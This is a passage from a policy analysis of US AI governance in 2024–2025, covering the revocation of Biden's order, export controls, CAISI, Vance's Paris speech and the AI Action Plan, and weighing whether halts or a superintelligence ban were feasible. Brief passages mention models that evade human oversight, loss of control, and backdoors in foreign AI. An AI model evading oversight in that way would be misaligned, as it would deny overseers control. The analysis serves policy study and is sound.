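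The doubts about measurement were more serious. Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover something so vast. LawAI, a legal research group, warned that compute thresholds may become obsolete. The December bill was particularly vulnerable to this because the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to the threshold, and Congress would have had to pass them. The bill sensibly used compute to decide which models needed testing, and based the decision to block a model on the test results. But nobody had yet written criteria for separating acceptable results from dangerous ones, and the AI Safety Institute's tests that autumn had none either.

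### Support for blocking and for banning

Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent sponsored the December bill, which included powers to block models that posed named dangers. Hawley and Graham had separately supported licensing. These senators were a small group in a Senate of 100, but their support shows that blocking the release of dangerous models was within the range of respectable opinion in 2024, including among senators who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

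No member of that Congress is known to have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence as such; the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act came only in 2026. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. None of them proposed a ban, even on that assumption. Montgomery asked for transparency and rules for the riskiest uses. Gary Marcus, a scientist who had become a critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines, and Altman wanted the licensing agency he had proposed.

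## January 2025: the revocation and what survived it

In its platform of 8 July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The two-sentence promise does not mention reports, safety tests or weapons. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

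### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the AI order along with 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section gives reasons for the whole batch, such as diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but none of them concerns AI. A president can revoke an order without giving a reason or finding that the danger behind it has passed.

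Trump gave his reasons for revoking Biden's AI order three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump described earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation and wanted systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not identify any provision of Biden's order that had slowed a company or biased a model.

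Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Trump therefore told his advisers on science, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. For limits on companies, the exemptions could matter more than formal repeal, because they could leave a rule without effect long before an agency removed it.

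The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Eric Gastfriend, who ran the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, according to Fortune (2025). He also said agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the first order.

### What ended and what continued

| Measure | What happened to it |
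| --- | --- |
| Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed rule for quarterly reports | Never became final |
| Voluntary commitments of 2023 | Continued |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued, since they were agreements with the AI Safety Institute and did not depend on the order |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | Stayed in force at first, while the national security adviser reviewed all of Biden's memoranda of this kind |
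| Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on AI data centres and power | Continued until Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |
| Memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI | Rewritten in April 2025 |

The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which memoranda to rescind. In the meantime, the October memorandum still directed AISI to test frontier models if the companies cooperated, so AISI had a presidential instruction to run the tests even without the 2023 order.

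Trump revoked a batch of orders, including some that Biden had signed as late as 16 January, but he left in place the order meant to speed up data centre construction. That order, which helped companies build bigger models, outlasted the one that required companies to report them. The notes to the US Code that Counsel Stack reproduces record the data centre order's revocation six months later.

The statutes behind the reporting rules also survived, including the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to demand the reports. In March, Trump told the Speaker of the House that a national emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect. President Obama had declared it in 2015, and Biden's AI order had affected it. A later president could therefore restore much of the old system about as quickly as Trump ended it.

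### A halt that rests on an executive order

Biden's AI order lasted 448 days, until it was revoked on 20 January 2025 as one line in a list of 78. If the order had included a power to halt, the Commerce Department could have used it in December 2024 to stop a company whose model gave novices real help in making a pathogen. The revocation would have ended that halt with the model unchanged, unless the department had found another legal basis. Nobody would have had to test the safeguards or review the case.

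The company would also have expected the repeal. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and Trump won the election on 5 November, 11 weeks before he took office. A developer facing an expensive programme of safeguards could simply have waited. Even before the election, a company that gave Trump a 50% chance of winning would have had less reason to start.

A new president might have hesitated to lift a halt on a model that the government had publicly found dangerous. Dropping reporting requirements that few voters have heard of is politically much easier. But a halt should last until the safeguards work, and one imposed by executive order lasts only as long as successive presidents want it to. The Romney group's bill of December 2024 would have avoided this problem by putting the power to order a halt in a statute.

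### The export rule of Biden's last week

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a much stricter measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes new controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. The rule was issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than the AI order, so it remained in place when Trump revoked the order on his first day.

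The weight controls covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, almost exactly the reporting threshold in Biden's order. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets out the tiers roughly as follows.

| Tier | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
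| 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they gave certain assurances | No licence for companies based there, though weights kept outside these countries needed strong security |
| Most other countries | Licences likely up to a national allocation, then refusal | Licences for companies based there likely to be refused |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licences likely to be refused | Licences likely to be refused |

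The allocation for an ordinary second-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The allocation therefore equaled roughly 49,000 H100s, which, running together at 40 percent of their peak speed, would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit would have made it harder for such a country to compete in frontier AI, but a developer could still have trained a frontier model there.

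The rule did contain one direct restriction on training. Companies could apply for "validated end user" status, which let them build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment of chips. In return, they needed the bureau's permission to train a controlled model outside the United States and its 18 partners. This was closer to a halt than anything in the 2023 order, but it depended on where a company trained a model, not on what the model could do. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would ensure that frontier training infrastructure "remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

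The rule did not restrict how developers trained models in the United States. If a Californian company had a closed model above the threshold that could guide a novice through making a weapon, it could have kept training the model and sold it to Americans. It could also have let foreigners among its permanent staff work with the weights, because the rule exempted such employees of American and partner-country companies from the usual "deemed export" restriction. But it would have needed a licence to send the weights to a company based in Brazil, and probably would not have got one.

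The company could also have escaped the controls by publishing the weights, since the rule did not cover open models. This would have made the dangerous capability available to everyone, including the Chinese companies the rule was meant to keep out. The rule also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, even above 10²⁶ operations. That exemption makes sense for an export control, because there is little point in withholding from China what it can already download. It would make much less sense in a tripwire, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when an equally capable one is already public.

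The rule's security requirements were stricter than those in any earlier federal text. Companies that stored controlled weights abroad under the exemption had to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave, so that a thief could not quietly copy the model through an ordinary connection. Karnofsky's scheme would need this kind of protection.

### A press release disables the rule

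On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, who headed the bureau, told his staff not to enforce it. The bureau promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement.

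Neither step followed quickly, and exporters faced a rule that was still law but that nobody enforced. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told an advisory committee in June that she would advise a client to comply with the rules as published. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). The bureau sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The bureau's published plans had said the final rule would rescind parts of the Biden rule and set up a simpler system.

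Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether the May announcement was a rule. In a 2026 decision, GAO accepted the department's position that it had only begun the rescission and that the Biden rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. But GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the Biden rule counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as Pillsbury explained. The department should therefore have sent that instruction to Congress, where members could have tried to overturn it, but had not.

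This episode weakens the case for relying on agency rules instead of executive orders. The export rule was formally more durable than Biden's order, and the department still had not repealed it a year after the announcement. But an official made it ineffective in a day by telling his staff not to enforce it. A statute that lets an agency decide when to enforce a halt would have a similar weakness, although Congress could reduce it by making the duty to stop automatic or by letting others sue to enforce it.

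The chip controls from October 2022 and October 2023 stayed in force, so companies still needed licences to send the most advanced chips to China and several other countries. On the day it withdrew the rule, the department also published three pieces of guidance warning companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, letting American chips train Chinese models, and buyers who secretly pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that exporters would have to check their customers more carefully. But a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expected that, after formal rescission, no US export control would restrict renting computing power over the internet.

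The administration thus kept binding controls on who could buy the hardware but dropped those on the models themselves. It also kept the underlying power under the 2018 Act, which, as GAO noted, lets the president regulate exports and certain high-risk activities of US persons. In 2026, the administration used export controls to stop a model.

### From AISI to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation under a new name. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

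This is an odd description of AISI, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone. Its guidance and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary.

Most of AISI's testing work carried over to CAISI. AISI had tested the Claude and o1 models for cyber and biological capabilities. Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to help companies write voluntary standards, and to work with the military and the intelligence agencies on ways to evaluate models.

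Two other tasks show a change of purpose. CAISI was to examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence, and to compare the capabilities of American and rival models. It was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In Seoul a year earlier, American officials had agreed to work with other governments on thresholds for severe risk. An agency told to resist foreign regulation might still work on thresholds, but it would be poorly suited to negotiating a shared duty to stop.

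Lutnick's list of risks is also narrower than Biden's. It omits models that evade human control, although the words "such as" leave room for them. He mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. If CAISI followed the list closely, it would gather evidence for a tripwire on weapons but very little for one on loss of control, the danger most relevant to superintelligence.

Reactions differed over how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported both a new focus on AI's commercial potential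 and continued work on safety. MacKenzie was more accurate about testing, and Carvao about diplomacy. Testing matters more for a tripwire, because a government can replace its negotiators faster than it can train people to evaluate a frontier model.

### Was the revocation justified?

Supporters of the revocation argued that the order burdened companies, built political bias into AI and weakened the United States against China. The burden argument is weak for the reporting rules. The Commerce Department had estimated their total burden at 5,000 hours a year, for an industry that was spending billions of dollars on computing. The bias argument concerned the order's sections on discrimination and civil rights, which Trump could have revoked while keeping the reporting rules.

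Competition with China is a much better reason to oppose a halt than to oppose a reporting requirement, which does not delay a training run. A supporter of the revocation could reply that governments use reports to prepare for licensing, so anyone who fears licensing should object early. That worry is reasonable, given the licensing plans then circulating in the Senate, but Trump did not raise it in either order.

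Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a better argument when the platform came out in 2024. He said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden had claimed too much authority for himself and should have worked with Congress first. The revocation partly supports him, since Trump could undo the order without Congress because Biden had issued it without Congress. Thierer also claimed that the order derailed bipartisan momentum for a law, which is harder to accept. Romney, Reed, Moran and King published their framework almost six months after Biden signed the order, and used the same compute threshold.

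The platform's promise had already worried some AI experts in 2024, according to Time. The strongest criticism of the revocation is that the government lost information about what companies were building. Section 4.2 had applied to every American developer above the threshold, whether or not it wanted to cooperate. AISI's voluntary agreements of August 2024 covered two companies, and both could leave. After January 2025, a developer with no such agreement could train a model of any size without telling the federal government.

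The Commerce Department never published what companies had told it, so it is hard to know how much the government lost. Few models had reached 10²⁶ operations by January 2025, but several companies were about to pass that figure, so the reports would probably soon have become more useful if they had continued.

### Halts and superintelligence in the texts of 2025

Neither of Trump's January orders mentions superintelligence or halting a dangerous model. The same is true of the Republican platform, Lutnick's statement and the announcement that withdrew the export rule. Trump and his officials objected to burdens, bias and Biden's diplomacy. They did not consider in these texts what the government should do if a test showed that a model could help a novice kill thousands of people.

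The revocation nevertheless made a federal tripwire harder to build. The Commerce Department could no longer count on knowing who was training the largest models or what their tests had found. An administration that expected to need a halt soon would probably have kept the reports, which cost little and already had a legal basis. This suggests that Trump's officials gave a halt little thought or thought it unlikely to be necessary. They might still have agreed to one after a clear warning, and Lutnick kept the government testing for several of the capabilities that could provide such a warning.

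The evidence on a ban is stronger, though still indirect. Trump made AI dominance the goal of federal policy, and a ban on superintelligence would require the leading country to forgo the most powerful system it could build. He could have supported both only if he had decided that such a system would threaten American security more than serve it, and nothing in the January orders suggests that he had.

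## February 2025: Vice President Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice President JD Vance addressed world leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He argued against restricting AI at much greater length than Trump had in either of his January orders. He spoke for about 15 minutes and did not mention superintelligence, a pause in AI development, or what a government should do about a model that fails a safety test. In May, he discussed a pause in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat.

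France had already moved the summits away from safety before Vance spoke. The UK government was using the name "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, months before Trump's election. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI and attract investment. More than 1,000 people took part in the Paris summit, while Britain had capped its 2023 summit at 100.

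### Four priorities

In the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance set out four priorities for the administration:

- keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide, and make the United States the partner other countries choose
- avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"
- keep AI free from ideological bias and prevent its use for authoritarian censorship
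- make AI a tool for creating American jobs

Vance began by telling the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He thought that conferences on new technology were often too averse to risk and that AI called for the opposite attitude. His argument was about emphasis, and he did not claim that AI could never help someone build a weapon or that such help would be harmless.

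Vance then said that restricting AI's development "now" would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. This objection applies directly to a superintelligence ban but much less to a tripwire halt. He did not discuss what should happen once a model proved dangerous.

Vance cited two European laws as evidence that regulation does harm. He complained that the Digital Services Act makes American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, imposes endless compliance costs on small firms, some of which block European users. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" with attracting investment, and expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world might spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States.

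The cost to small firms is a fair complaint about the GDPR, but neither it nor the Digital Services Act deals with dangerous AI capabilities. Vance did not mention the EU's AI Act, which does cover the most capable models. American developers kept training larger models while Biden's reporting rules were in force, which suggests that the effect of regulation depends heavily on what a rule requires. It does not show that a halt would be cheap, because a halt would cost a company far more than a report does.

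### Incumbents and builders

Vance then said that calls for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Vance's suspicion that large AI companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from competition had some basis. Sam Altman had proposed licensing in 2023, when OpenAI had the best-known model on the market, and a large company can afford lawyers and testers that a new rival cannot. But the argument applies poorly to frontier thresholds. The Commerce Department had expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds in Biden's order, and the startups and graduate students whom Vance promised to protect were nowhere near them. The argument also doesn't explain why Yoshua Bengio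 and Senator Josh Hawley, neither of whom was selling a model, wanted binding rules. Vance's concern is still worth considering for any particular rule, because one that required every small developer to pay for expensive tests might well entrench the leading companies.

In the speech's best-known line, which was about competition, Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," but by building, and he gave power plants and chip factories as examples. Press reports often quoted only the first half. In context, he was urging Europe to produce more energy and stop losing its industry. A country could build those plants and factories and still hold back a particular model, although fewer investors might fund them if they expected the government to stop the models that would use them.

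Vance also promised that AI would "never replace human beings" and that its most immediate uses would supplement workers. It's hard to tell whether he doubted that anyone would soon build superintelligence or expected people to keep their jobs anyway. If he doubted it, he was defending a much less powerful technology than the one a ban would prohibit.

### "Out the window"

Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He called such weapons dangerous in the wrong hands and incredible tools for liberty in the right ones. He argued that countries that held themselves back on AI, which people could also regard as dangerous, would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

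Vance then said that "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that short accounts of the speech usually leave out. He added that "focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

Vance did not specify which concerns remained, who should deal with them, or whether any could justify stopping a company. He gave some indication elsewhere in the speech, where he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He therefore accepted that some AI capabilities are dangerous, at least when an adversary has them.

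The comparison with a sword fits misuse but not loss of control. A government can try to keep a model that explains how to make a pathogen away from terrorists, as it does with weapons, and a tripwire halt would be one way to do so. But a model that evades human oversight is dangerous in anyone's hands. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions to CAISI similarly covered weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. In practice, the qualification thus amounted to testing, with no duty to stop.

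### The declaration that Washington and London refused

The summit ended with a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. CSIS counted 61 signatories, including China. The signatories wanted AI to be safe, open, ethical and accessible. They agreed to set up a platform for public-interest AI, study AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories, and do more about AI's environmental impact.

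The summit declaration would not have bound the United States. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note circulated before the summit, treats it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). The declaration also contained no request that anyone stop training or releasing a model.

Reuters reported that the United States offered no immediate explanation for refusing to sign, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to set out its reasons. According to CSIS, American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reports that an official from a signatory country, who was present for talks on the text, also mentioned multilateralism. These accounts of the American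 objections agree, but they are second-hand.

Britain explained its position in a letter from the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that her government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". On this account, Britain found the declaration too weak, while the Americans reportedly found it too multilateral. Twycross added that Britain still intended to pass AI legislation.

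Some doubted the British explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. A Downing Street spokesperson denied that the decision was about the United States, but John Tasioulas, a professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought a wish to align with Washington was part of the reason.

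The American refusal to sign the declaration is weak evidence of how the administration would respond to a proposed halt to AI development, because the declaration did not propose one. A treaty on dangerous models would also not need to mention diversity or the environment. But it would need other countries to take part, and an administration that would not endorse even a non-binding call for international coordination was unlikely to start negotiating a binding agreement soon.

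### What became of the Seoul thresholds

Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 had planned for governments to consider proposals for severe-risk thresholds at the Paris summit. CSIS's list of the declaration's commitments includes no thresholds, and its analyst Laura Caroli wrote that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. Many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks had done so by then, but none presented its framework at the summit. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead.

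The change of administration in Washington probably made agreement harder, but it was not the only cause. France had planned a summit about other things, and Caroli pointed out that the much larger guest list made consensus harder to reach. A week before the summit, Bengio and more than a hundred contributors published the first *International AI Safety Report*. Governments therefore had more evidence about dangerous capabilities than in Seoul, but they still had not agreed on the point at which a capability became intolerable.

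### How others received the speech

Supporters praised the speech for the same reasons that safety researchers criticized it. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's "full-throated rejection" of European regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used. The institute preferred "permissionless innovation", in which developers may proceed unless someone shows a reason to stop them. Michael Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

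These are reasonable objections to a rule that makes every developer prove its product harmless. They apply fully to a superintelligence ban but less to a tripwire, because a believer in permissionless innovation could accept a dangerous test result as the reason to stop.

Many critics faulted the summit more than Vance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", CSIS reported. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Vance's supporters could reply that Amodei runs the kind of incumbent Vance had warned about. That is a reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely, but it doesn't refute them, and it doesn't apply to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that sells no AI.

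European leaders disagreed with Vance less than the day's drama suggested. According to the BBC, Macron defended regulation, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who did not stay to listen, but she too talked mostly about opportunity. She announced €50 billion of new investment on top of €150 billion pledged by companies and investors. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) observed that Europe appeared to be having second thoughts about its own rules. Tasioulas welcomed the declaration's shift from existential threats towards human rights and the future of work. Of the governments at the summit, Washington was the most hostile to regulation, but few of the others were arguing for a halt.

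### The May interview and the argument about China

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV for the Interesting Times podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), released on 21 May. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he worried that the United States might pause and China might not.

Vance's answer is more direct evidence on halts than anything in the Paris speech, because the question was about stopping. He cited China, a reason that depends on circumstances, which suggests that he did not think AI was too valuable ever to stop. Still, the conversation also covered immigration and trade, and Vance could not have decided the matter alone.

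John Sherman of the Pentagon and Senator Mike Rounds had used the same argument against the pause letter in 2023. The argument is that if the United States stops, China will carry on and overtake it, and that a world in which China leads in AI is worse than one in which America leads, even after counting the risks of continuing.

This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one against a short pause. An American company nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival could take three months to fix its safeguards and still be six months ahead. The third step also depends on the kind of danger. American leadership might still be worth the risk of continuing if a model helps terrorists, but a country gains little from being the first to build a model that nobody can control.

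In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem, We Are*, another episode of Douthat's podcast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the competition between the United States and China a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. China also signed the Paris declaration, and its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, expressed willingness to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. Such statements are easy to make, and China had not joined the threshold agreement in Seoul. Neither these statements nor Vance's worry shows whether China would stop.

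Under a verified mutual pause, the argument's first step no longer holds, because China would stop too. The remaining objection is that China might cheat. A violation that went unnoticed for years would make the pause unilateral, so inspectors would need to be able to find a secret training run before China could benefit from it.

The table shows roughly how long a hidden cluster of Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. An H100 draws up to 700 watts.

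| Hidden chips | Time to finish the run | Power for the chips alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 70 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 0.7 megawatts |

The fastest of these clusters would finish between two quarterly inspections, but it would be hard to hide because it would use as much electricity as a town. A cluster a tenth of the size could fit in an ordinary industrial building, but it would have to stay hidden for more than nine months. Large declared data centres would need continuous monitoring, because their owners could otherwise run forbidden training between visits. Verification therefore looks difficult but not hopeless, though it would get harder as newer chips do the same work with less power and developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Inspectors would also need to find smuggled and Chinese-made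 chips, which would not appear in American sales records.

A mutual tripwire has another problem that a mutual ban on large training runs avoids. The leading country will usually reach the dangerous capability first. If the agreement stops only the developer that reaches it, an American company would have to halt while its Chinese rivals kept training until they reached it and had to stop too. They would catch up without overtaking, and the United States would lose its lead unless its company fixed the safeguards in time. The two governments would also have to agree on the tests and let outsiders run them on their best models, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

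The argument about China rules out a long unilateral pause, but not a mutual one that inspectors can check. It also shows what a mutual agreement would have to achieve. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal laboratory, was at least looking at cooperation that spring, and its *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) came out in April. Vance was inclined against cooperation. In Paris he warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He was talking about buying their cameras and 5G equipment, and verification exists for countries that do not trust each other, but the remark suggests he would have wanted very intrusive inspections.

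### Room for a halt, but not for a ban

The speech and the interview suggest that Vance would have refused a long halt that applied only to American companies. It is less clear what he would have supported if a test had shown that an American model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Blocking the model's release would have been consistent with his promise to protect AI from misuse and with his remark that not all safety concerns go out the window, but merely warning the company would also have been consistent with the speech. A halt that China verifiably observed would have met the objection he gave Douthat, although in Paris he did not propose seeking one.

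Vance left much less room for a ban. He promised that "the most powerful AI systems are built in the US", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on the most powerful system of all. Verification would not resolve this conflict, because American leadership was a goal in itself as well as a defence against China. This reading is uncertain mainly because Vance described AI as a tool that makes workers more productive, and he may have rejected limits on that tool without considering a system that could do nearly all of their work.

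## July 2025: the AI Action Plan and the effort to stop state laws

On 23 July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the strategy that President Trump had requested in January. The Plan covers the dangers of advanced AI in more detail than either of his January orders. Federal experts were to test whether the most powerful models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but the Plan has no rule for stopping a model that does badly on these tests. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a measure, backed by Trump's technology advisers, that would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years.

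### Three pillars

Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the introduction with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it. Their recommendations fall under three headings, or "pillars":

- innovation, including fewer regulations, support for open models and faster adoption of AI
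- infrastructure, including permits for data centres, a bigger power grid and chip factories
- international diplomacy and security, including exports of American AI, export controls, tests of frontier models and biosecurity

Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, put the plan's total at over 90 federal actions, while the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations. None was binding on companies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* classifies the plan as applying mainly to government, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes its policy goals as nonbinding.

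The White House also said Trump had revoked Biden's AI order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a reason he had left out in January. An administration that revokes a reporting duty for fear of what might follow would presumably oppose a licensing requirement. It would presumably also oppose a power to halt a model, which goes further than most licences do.

The Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", wording that leaves room for stricter rules later. Vance had similarly objected in Paris to restricting AI "now".

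### What would follow a bad test

Near the end of the Plan, in the passage closest to a tripwire, the White House accepted that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, through cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Agencies with weapons expertise would help, and the government would recruit leading researchers to keep the tests up to date.

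The Plan does not set a score at which a model counts as dangerous, or require developers to hand over their models. It also leaves open what should happen if CAISI finds that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum had at least instructed the institute to send such a finding to the developer, with recommendations.

The stated reason for the tests partly explains this gap. The White House expected the risks in American models to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have, because American companies lead in AI. A government that tests for this purpose is preparing its defences, so it can learn what it needs even if the model goes on sale the next day.

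The table applies the same questions to the other passages that bear on limits. None of them sets a capability threshold.

| Subject | What agencies would do | New duty for AI developers | What follows a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing methods | Publish guidelines, fund testbeds and meet twice a year | None | Regulators might in time use tests when they apply existing law |
| Interpretability and control | Fund research, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | None | Not addressed |
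| Incident response | Update emergency playbooks and share information on threats | None | Agencies limit the damage after a system fails |
| Biosecurity | Make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | None | Not linked to tests of AI models |
| Export controls | Control more parts of chip-making machines and explore location checks on AI chips | None on training or release | Not linked to tests of AI models |

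In the Plan's passage on research, the White House wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It therefore wanted research on control and on interpretability, which studies how a model reaches its outputs. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper, defines control as ensuring that AI systems remain in human control. The Plan was broader than the instructions Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given CAISI a month earlier, which left loss of control off the list of risks.

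But the White House justified the research as useful, because the armed forces could rely on a model when lives were at stake if they could predict its behavior. Someone who wanted a superintelligence ban would conclude from the same ignorance that nobody should build a much more capable system until the research had succeeded, whereas the Plan lets the research and the building continue together.

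The biosecurity passage addresses the same danger as Karnofsky's main tripwire, but at a later stage. A novice who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen may still have to buy the genetic material. A supplier that screens orders checks the requested sequence against known dangerous ones and verifies the customer's identity. The White House also wanted suppliers to share data, which would make it harder for a customer rejected by one company to buy from another. Screening is worth having whatever AI companies do, because it also catches people who never used a model. It would not help against cyberattacks or a model that nobody can control.

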